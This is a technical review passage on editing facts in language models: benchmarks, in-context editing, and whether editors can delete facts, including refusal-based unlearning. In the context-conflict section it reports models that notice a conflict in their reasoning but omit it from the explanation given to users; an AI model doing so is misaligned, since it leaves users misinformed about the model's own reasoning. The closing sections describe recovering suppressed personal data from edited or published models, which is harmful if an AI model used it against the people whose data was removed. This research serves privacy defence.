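Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark to test what follows from an edit. It contains 2,000 insertions of recent facts and 2,000 modifications that replace a true object with a false one. Half of the modifications are for randomly chosen subjects and half are for popular ones.

Suppose an edit adds a new sibling for Prince. Some test questions might be about that sibling's profession, or about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Others test whether the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson" and whether his mother stays the same. The in-context editor here is simpler than IKE because it uses no worked examples, only a sentence that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact.

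The table gives average accuracy on these questions in percent.

| Model and editor | Recent facts (insertion) | Random subjects (modification) | Popular subjects (modification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 57.5 | 48.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-NeoX, ROME | 71.4 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, in context | 69.9 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 60.8 | 48.7 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA 7B, in context | 82.8 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
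| GPT-3, in context | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

In-context editing beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA and 12 on GPT-NeoX across the three sets. The scores for in-context editing did not differ consistently between insertions and modifications.

ROME and MEMIT did best on the insertions in every model, although one would expect the opposite if they needed an old fact. Part of this lead comes from one test, which checks whether existing objects survive when an edit adds another. With ROME on LLaMA, accuracy on that test was 97.6% for recent facts and 17.8% for random subjects. Without that test, the two averages would be 53.5% and 54.8%, so the lead over random subjects would disappear.

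In-context editing's lead on popular subjects comes instead from preserving the subject's other facts. After a ROME edit, LLaMA still correctly answered 59.3% of questions about a subject's other, unaffected facts in the recent set, but only 20.6% in the popular set. In-context editing scored 78% on both sets.

The sets also differ in ways unrelated to the old fact. The recent facts are true, and their objects are much better known on average. Cohen and colleagues also assumed, without testing, that the models lacked these facts.

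RippleEdits scores only edits that have already worked on the direct question. It therefore compares the consequences of successful insertions and modifications, and can't show which kind succeeds more often. The number of scored edits of each kind doesn't show this either, because an edit is scored only if it also has test questions that the unedited model could answer.

Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures of each editor by hand. With in-context editing, LLaMA returned to the original answer in 11% of its failures, compared with 20.5% for ROME. In another 71% of its failures, LLaMA gave no real answer and wrote something like "unknown".

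### When the model keeps its own answer

In-context editing is harder when the model has a well-established old fact than when that fact is missing. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) could measure this in *LMEnt* because they had trained their own models, with up to a billion parameters, on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled mentions of entities. For example, they could count how many training steps included mentions of both France and Paris.

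They then gave the largest model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted an edit as successful if the model continued with "Rome". Edits succeeded most often when the subject and its original answer had appeared together in at most 10 training steps, and less often when they had appeared together in 100 or more. A weak link between the subject and the new answer also made success more likely, but the effect was smaller.

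The model's resistance to edits also grew during training. At the first checkpoint, 58% to 78% of edits succeeded, but after about one pass through the text the model resisted edits to strongly associated facts. Edits to the final model worked better on facts that it had alternately got right and wrong during training.

All of these edits were modifications, because the researchers used only questions the model had answered correctly at some checkpoint. If the trend extends to facts the model never encountered, insertion should be the easiest case.

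Newer models follow a false statement in the prompt much more often, at least when they haven't already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered first and then received the same sentence as a new source, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

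In this second setting, all five models tested followed the false sentence less often when the subject was popular. The effect was strongest in Llama 4 Maverick, which followed the false sentence 84.6% of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 53.8% for the most popular third. Popularity here means Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how strongly a model has learned a fact.

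Instructions in the prompt can affect the answer even more than popularity does. The models answered according to the false sentence almost every time when they were told to rely only on the document, but the rate fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model, when they were told to use their own knowledge. An in-context edit can therefore fail because of other text in the prompt.

Whether a model accepts a stated fact also depends on what the statement says. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that models were least likely to accept openly counterfactual claims, and that GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. A user who gets an edited answer may therefore never learn that the model's stored answer was different.

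Researchers have looked for the source of this competition in the attention heads. Earlier work cited by Jeripity Venkata distinguishes context heads, which mainly bring in text from the prompt, from memory heads, which mainly bring in stored facts. But according to later work cited in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to make a model follow its prompt reliably.

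### Length, retrieval and permanence

Worked examples make the prompt longer. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026) found in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* that IKE prompts for Qwen2.5 7B averaged 959 tokens. At that length, a thousand edits, each with its own examples, would need almost a million tokens.

Replacing the examples with trained vectors placed before and after the new fact cut the average prompt to 58 tokens and the time per query from 0.17 to 0.03 seconds. Training the vectors took about 15.5 hours, so the method saves time overall only after roughly 398,000 queries.

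Tests on Llama 3 8B show that this newer model still benefits when the prompt contains more than a bare statement of the fact. The scores are percentages for CounterFact.

| Prompt | Efficacy | Paraphrase accuracy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.5 | 9.8 | 89.4 |
| New fact alone | 100 | 89.4 | 49.4 |
| IKE | 100 | 99.3 | 84.4 |
| Trained vectors | 100 | 99.8 | 88.6 |

Other edits in the prompt can reduce specificity even though the weights never change. In a further test with the trained vectors, Youssef and colleagues added 100 unrelated edits to each prompt. Efficacy stayed at 100%, but specificity fell from 90.2% to 74.8%.

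The results also depend on how the examples in the prompt are chosen. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, on which IKE had an efficacy of 78.0% and a specificity of 52.0%. An earlier method, DR-IKE, rewarded the selection step only for successful edits. It learned to discard the retain examples, so efficacy rose to 85.0% but specificity fell to 34.7%. Wang and colleagues added penalties for failing on rewordings and for changing neighbouring facts, which raised efficacy to 92.0% and specificity to 57.7%. They attribute the remaining weakness to the limits of learning from a prompt.

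Someone with many edits has to choose which facts to put in the prompt, as well as which examples. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the edits in an external store and fetching only those relevant to each question. This raises the same problem as in SERAC, which is recognising which queries an edit applies to. An unusual name makes this easier, because "Leighanna Smith" matches little besides her entry. But a question about the director of one of her films might not retrieve her birthplace.

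Wang and colleagues distinguish IKE from retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents to supplement a model's knowledge, because IKE is meant to overwrite particular facts. For Smith this distinction largely disappears, because there is no earlier fact to overwrite.

IKE doesn't change the model's weights, even for Messi. Zheng and colleagues counted an original fact as forgotten if its probability fell by more than half, which happened in 99.3% of cases with ROME and 50.5% with IKE. With IKE, the loss ends when the added text is removed from the prompt. The model then answers "Paris Saint-Germain" for Messi again and goes back to guessing a birthplace for Smith. Making either edit permanent requires training it into the weights, for instance by context distillation.

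## Can any of these editors delete a fact?

Suppose John Smith asks a company to remove his address from its language model. None of the editors described so far can carry out this request as it stands, because each needs a target answer. Removing an entry from a side memory doesn't help, since it only restores the answer the model gave before the edit.

A user therefore has to choose something for the model to produce instead of "1234 Oak Street". Researchers have tried refusals such as "I don't know", a meaningless word, a wrong answer, and the end-of-text token. The erasure objective that Hase and colleagues tried needs no replacement, but the standard versions of these editors don't use it.

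### Is a refusal a deletion?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, argue that it can be. Unlearning is the usual name for removing knowledge from a trained model. If $x$ is a question whose correct answer $y$ the model should forget, they require the new model $f'$ to satisfy

$$f'(x) \neq y$$

and to answer all other questions as before. An editor that makes the model answer "I don't know" meets this condition. They add that developers already train chat models to admit ignorance, so a refusal is how such a model should respond to a question about something it has never encountered. This argument doesn't carry over to a model like GPT-J, which has no such training and would simply guess.

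*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) extends the idea from single facts to everything a model stores about an entity, such as Jackie Chan. The edited model should give an uncertain or empty response to any question about him. In one respect this should suit locate-then-edit methods better than adding several facts about a new person. The facts about Chan share nearly the same key, but they don't conflict because they can all have the same target.

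The weakness of the argument is that $f'(x) \neq y$ asks for very little. A model that answers "1235 Oak Street" satisfies it, and so does one that still stores the address and declines to give it. Li and colleagues also mention a stricter ideal, in which the model resembles one trained from scratch without the forgotten data. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", treats this as the definition. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ the part to forget, the standard of comparison is the model

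$$\text{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

A model retrained on the remaining data might refuse, answer confidently from that data, or get part of the answer right. For example, if the remaining data placed John Smith's employer in Leeds, the model might guess a street in Leeds. Training a model to refuse does not in itself make it resemble the retrained one. *Position* accepts that refusal may be appropriate when the aim is only to avoid disclosing something.

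A refusal edit also probably leaves the old fact in the model, because it uses the same formulas as an ordinary edit, and ordinary edits mostly hide old facts. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) reports that Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) could still recover information deleted with ROME and MEMIT by examining hidden states and rewording questions.

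### Forty facts in Llama 2

Li and colleagues tested refusal targets on 217 questions about the real world, such as who wrote a well-known book. They tried to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget 40 of the answers and keep the rest. Their main score is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. The score was 0.82 before unlearning, and it should fall for the 40 targeted answers and stay high for the others.

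The table includes two conventional unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the facts it should forget and well on the facts it should retain. Preference optimisation trains it to give "I don't know" answers.

| Method | Forgotten facts | Forgotten facts, reworded | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
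| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

ROME and MEMIT have the lowest overlap on the facts to be forgotten, but only because they broke the model, which could no longer answer the other questions either. MEMIT may have done worse because Li and colleagues, to save computation, used a smaller sample to estimate its matrix of existing keys. AlphaEdit used the same reduced sample and still did best overall. GRACE kept the other facts intact but made the model forget little, and almost nothing when the questions were reworded. It also fails to recognise rewordings after ordinary edits.

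These rankings depend on the model. In Mistral 7B, WISE lowered the overlap to 0.05 on the facts it was supposed to remove, but also to 0.13 on the facts it was supposed to keep. In Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit left an overlap of 0.52 on the facts it was supposed to remove.

A low overlap shows that the model no longer writes the answer, but it may still assign the answer a high probability. Li and colleagues also report the probability of the correct answer. On the forgotten facts it was 0.35 after both AlphaEdit and GRACE, even though GRACE had left most of the answers in place. Taken at face value, this means that AlphaEdit made the model refuse to answer but left the answer about as likely as before. But the measure is hard to trust, because it was 0.82 for the model that MEMIT had broken.

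The wording of the refusal matters too. When the target was a stock phrase, models edited with AlphaEdit sometimes produced odd tokens instead of a sentence. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusal for each question, such as "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter". In a test with 20 facts, this cut AlphaEdit's overlap on reworded questions from 0.21 to 0.10. The change also helped WISE slightly on reworded questions, but WISE's overlap on the original questions rose from 0.26 to 0.46, which means the model forgot less.

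### One refusal for several questions

ROME and MEMIT broke Llama 2 because they made too many edits. Deleting facts can take fewer edits than changing them, because several deleted facts can share one target. Changing the Space Needle's location and Messi's club requires a different object for each, but "I don't know" is a suitable response to questions about either. Li and colleagues joined several questions into one long prompt and gave it a single refusal as its target.

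The table shows the results for 80 facts. Each cell gives the overlap on forgotten facts and then on retained ones.

| Questions per edit | Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.02 / 0.42 | 0.07 / 0.71 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.05 / 0.67 | 0.05 / 0.70 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.59 / 0.83 |

With five questions per edit, both methods came close to AlphaEdit, which scored 0.11 and 0.75 on the same 80 facts. With ten questions per edit, the model kept its other facts but forgot few of the ones it was meant to forget. Li and colleagues suggest that longer prompts are harder for the edit to retain.

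It isn't obvious why merging works as well as it does. ROME takes its key from a single position, so an edit on a prompt about five subjects should mainly affect one of them. The edits may make the model more likely to refuse in general, which would explain both this and some of the loss on retained facts. Testing how often the model refuses questions about unrelated subjects would help settle this.

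### Comparing an edited model with a retrained one

Hossain and Kagal used TOFU, a benchmark that comes closer to the stricter definition. It consists of questions about invented authors. Because no model can know these authors beforehand, researchers can train one copy of Llama 2 7B on all of them and another on only 90%. The second copy shows how a model behaves when it has never learned the remaining 10%.

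They tried to remove that 10% from the first copy with ROME, WISE and IKE, using three kinds of target. For a question about a book by the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the targets were the word "dummy", a made-up title about cooking, and an evasive reply that mentions *Pride and Prejudice*. They chose "dummy" because it had worked better than "I don't know" with ROME in the earlier study by Patil and colleagues.

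To measure forgetting, TOFU compares how likely the model finds correct and incorrect answers to each question about the forgotten authors. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then checks whether these scores have the same distribution in the edited and retrained models. It uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$\max_x \left|F_{\text{edited}}(x) - F_{\text{retrained}}(x)\right|$$

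and converts it into a p-value. Hossain and Kagal count a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting, although it only means that the test found no clear difference. A separate utility score combines accuracy on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. The retrained model's utility is 0.614.

| Editor and target | Forgetting (p-value) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
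| ROME, wrong or evasive answer | no usable model | no usable model |
| WISE, "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.610 |
| WISE, wrong answer | below 0.001 | 0.603 |
| WISE, evasive answer | below 0.001 | 0.612 |
| IKE, "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.338 |
| IKE, wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| IKE, evasive answer | below 0.001 | 0.452 |

Only two combinations passed, and neither is a convincing deletion. ROME's low utility shows that it damaged the model well beyond its target. The overlap with correct answers was 0.04 for the forgotten authors but only 0.09 for the authors the model should have kept, for whom the retrained model scored 0.98. When asked about one author's genre, the edited model kept repeating "dummy".

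IKE passed the forgetting test with wrong answers even though the model still stores everything it learned about the forgotten authors. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that is following a false statement. The choice of wrong answers may also have helped IKE, because they came from TOFU's own list of incorrect answers. If the test uses the same list, the edit directly raises probabilities that the test measures.

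A model that has never learned about an invented author will often guess, so an edited model that gives a plausible false title can look more like the retrained model than one that refuses to answer. Forgetting can also go too far. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method that trains a model to do badly on the forgotten questions, averaged 0.85 on the comparison of correct and incorrect answers, while the retrained model scored 0.67. Gradient ascent failed the test because it made the correct answers less likely than they would be in a model that had never learned them. None of the four conventional unlearning methods in the study passed.

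### Why the two studies disagree about WISE

Li and colleagues rank WISE among the best editors for unlearning, whereas Hossain and Kagal found that it forgot almost nothing. The results differ mainly because the model in Hossain and Kagal's later study didn't use WISE's side memory when it generated text. It gave its original answers word for word, so the overlap on the authors it was meant to forget stayed above 0.96. This also explains part of WISE's high utility, since an edit that has no effect on an answer can't damage it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, WISE's refusals did appear in the generated answers.

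The disagreement is smaller for facts that a model learned through fine-tuning. TOFU uses such facts, about invented writers, and Li and colleagues ran a similar test with invented sales and employment contracts. After they used WISE to try to remove 20 of these facts from Llama 2, the overlap was still 0.68, and with 40 facts it was 0.81. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned facts differently. So WISE might have done poorly on TOFU even with its side memory switched on.

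The two studies also use different criteria for success. A model that consistently refuses to answer would score almost perfectly on Li and colleagues' measure of forgetting, but it could fail the other study's comparison with a retrained model.

### When the correct answer becomes "unknown"

A change to one fact can require deleting another. If Lionel Messi left Inter Miami for Inter Milan, Inter Miami would have no captain until it named a new one, so the right answer to "Who is the captain of Inter Miami?" would be "unknown" until then. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of such events in *Event-level Knowledge Editing*. Its factual test contains 1,374 questions with a known new answer and 797 where the old answer no longer holds and nothing replaces it.

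Six models answered questions with a description of the event in the prompt. When the correct answer was "unknown", GPT-4 got 63.6% right, compared with 79.9% for the other questions. GPT-J, which has no training in following instructions, scored 28.2% and 63.9%. Only GPT-3.5 did better when the answer was "unknown", with 67.8% against 60.0%.

This is harder than an ordinary refusal edit because the prompt doesn't mention the captaincy, so the model has to infer that the old answer is out of date. It also requires a different kind of deletion, because the model should retain the fact that Messi used to be the captain, whereas deleting John Smith's address should remove any earlier addresses too. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

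Peng and colleagues left out locate-then-edit methods because these work on triples and an event is not a triple. They included a version of SERAC, which answered only 20% to 31% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the model. They don't report its results for "unknown" separately, but its scope classifier was only 69% accurate, so it probably missed many questions that an event should affect.

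### Deleting facts about popular subjects

In *The Curse of Popularity*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024) examined whether the damage from deleting a fact depends on which entity the fact is about. They trained small GPT-2-style models on invented networks of 200 entities and 50 relations so that they could control which facts the models learned. Connections were spread fairly evenly in one network, while in the other, as in real data, a few entities had many connections and most had few.

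They used ROME to replace one object with a special "deleted" entity and measured how much accuracy fell across all the facts in the network. In the uneven network, this drop correlated strongly with the subject's number of connections (0.75 to 0.99 for models of different depths). In the even network, the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.30.

In Takahashi and colleagues' experiments, the largest loss from any single deletion was 1.13 percentage points and the average was below 0.1, yet they call the side effects of deleting facts about popular entities catastrophic. They make the fair point that a small share of a real model's knowledge is still a large number of facts, but nobody has yet shown that the effect is the same size in a real model.

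The shared key could explain the pattern. The subject always comes first in these three-word sentences, so all the facts about it have the same key, and a value that produces "deleted" for one relation may also do so for the others. Deleting one fact could then damage more facts when the subject has many. This would produce the correlation even if other subjects were unaffected. Scoring the subject's own facts separately from facts about other subjects would test this explanation.

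Takahashi and colleagues didn't check whether traces of the deleted fact remained. Their setup would suit this check because the models are small enough to train again without the fact, and doing so would provide the comparison that *Position* requires.

### Pushing the old value out

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, come closest to changing the algorithm itself for deletion. ROME only requires the matrix to return a new value. ZeroUnlearn also requires the new output to have nothing in common with the old one. Let $K_f$ hold the keys of the facts to forget, $M_f$ their current values, and $M_n$ the values for a neutral target, usually the token that ends a text. $K_0$ and $M_0$ are the keys and values to preserve. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ minimises

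$$\|M_f^T\hat{W}K_f\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_f - M_n\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_0 - M_0\|^2$$

The first term is zero when the new outputs are at right angles to the old values. The second term pulls the new outputs towards the neutral target, and the third protects other facts.

For small numbers of facts, ZeroUnlearn makes the first term exactly zero. It multiplies the old matrix by another matrix that removes every direction the old values occupy. Suppose a layer returns $(2, 0)$ for the Space Needle and $(5, 1)$ for another subject. Removing the direction of $(2, 0)$ sets the first entry of every output to zero, so the closest the layer can get to the other subject's value is $(0, 1)$. A real layer has thousands of directions, and Lin and colleagues argue that removing a few dozen leaves plenty for everything else. But the old value may carry other information about the Space Needle besides its city, and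 the edit would remove that too.

For larger batches, they use a variant that adds a change to the matrix, protects other keys as AlphaEdit does, and treats the first term as a goal instead of a strict condition. The table shows results in Llama 3.1 8B for 1,000 facts from each benchmark. All columns except the last show the average probability of the old answer, in percent. MQuAKE is another set of factual questions.

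| Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact, reworded | zsRE | MQuAKE | Specificity, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.7 | 22.5 | 40.7 | 64.9 | 23.4 |
| ROME | 27.3 | 22.7 | 40.8 | 62.6 | 23.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.3 | 5.6 | 34.6 | 29.9 | 19.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.5 | 2.9 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 15.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.3 | 31.4 | 27.5 | 13.3 |

ZeroUnlearn lowered the old answer's probability most, but only slightly more than AlphaEdit did, and it did more damage to neighbouring facts. ROME had almost no effect. This is strange because ROME can normally install a new object nearly every time, and it broke the model in both earlier studies. The cause is more likely to be how this experiment applied ROME than a general inability to suppress an answer.

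The remaining 31.4% on zsRE could be knowledge that survived or what any model would assign to answers that are easy to guess. The 0.0% on CounterFact is lower than deletion should produce, since a model that had never learned the Space Needle's location would still give Seattle some probability.

Lin and colleagues also tried leaving out the neutral target, so that ZeroUnlearn only removed the old values. In a smaller test on zsRE with the same model, the old answer's probability was 36.0% without the target and 32.7% with it. In Qwen3 4B, the target made almost no difference. "Hello." worked about as well as a target as "I don't know."

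In the study's plots, ZeroUnlearn's outputs at an edited layer are clearly separate from the original ones, while those of MEMIT and AlphaEdit overlap with them. This confirms that ZeroUnlearn changed that layer more thoroughly, as it was designed to do. But other layers may still hold the fact, and the study doesn't include attempts to recover it.

### Changed answers and removed knowledge

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish between suppressing an answer, weakening the model's internal representation of it, and true forgetting, which they define as making the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. They found no true forgetting in any group of methods they reviewed, including the group that contains localised editing. The table applies the distinction between output and knowledge to the editors discussed here.

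| Editor | Does the answer change? | Is the old knowledge gone? |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Yes, but many separate edits break the model | Probably not; earlier answers often return after ordinary edits |
| MEMIT | Yes, with the same risk | Probably not, though recovery is less complete than for ROME |
| AlphaEdit | Usually, with some loss of other facts | Not shown |
| ZeroUnlearn | Yes on CounterFact, less clearly elsewhere | Removed or reduced at the edited layers; untested beyond them |
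| SERAC | No separate test of deletion | No, the original weights are unchanged |
| GRACE | Rarely | No, the original weights are unchanged |
| WISE | Partly, if the side memory is in use | No, the original matrix is unchanged |
| IKE | Yes, but only wrong answers passed the TOFU test | No, the weights are unchanged |

How much it matters whether a fact is deleted or only suppressed depends on who might want it. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient for copyrighted text, because the concern is that the model will reproduce it. For personal data, they call for weakening the model's internal representations, because attackers can recover suppressed facts by retraining the model on a little related data. For dangerous technical knowledge, they require true forgetting.

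A refusal stored in a side memory could keep John Smith's address from most users if the company runs the model only on its own servers. If the company publishes the model, though, anyone who downloads it can switch off the side memory and ask for the address. A ROME edit can't be switched off this way because it changes the model's own weights, but researchers have recovered many pre-edit answers from ROME-edited weights without access to the original model.
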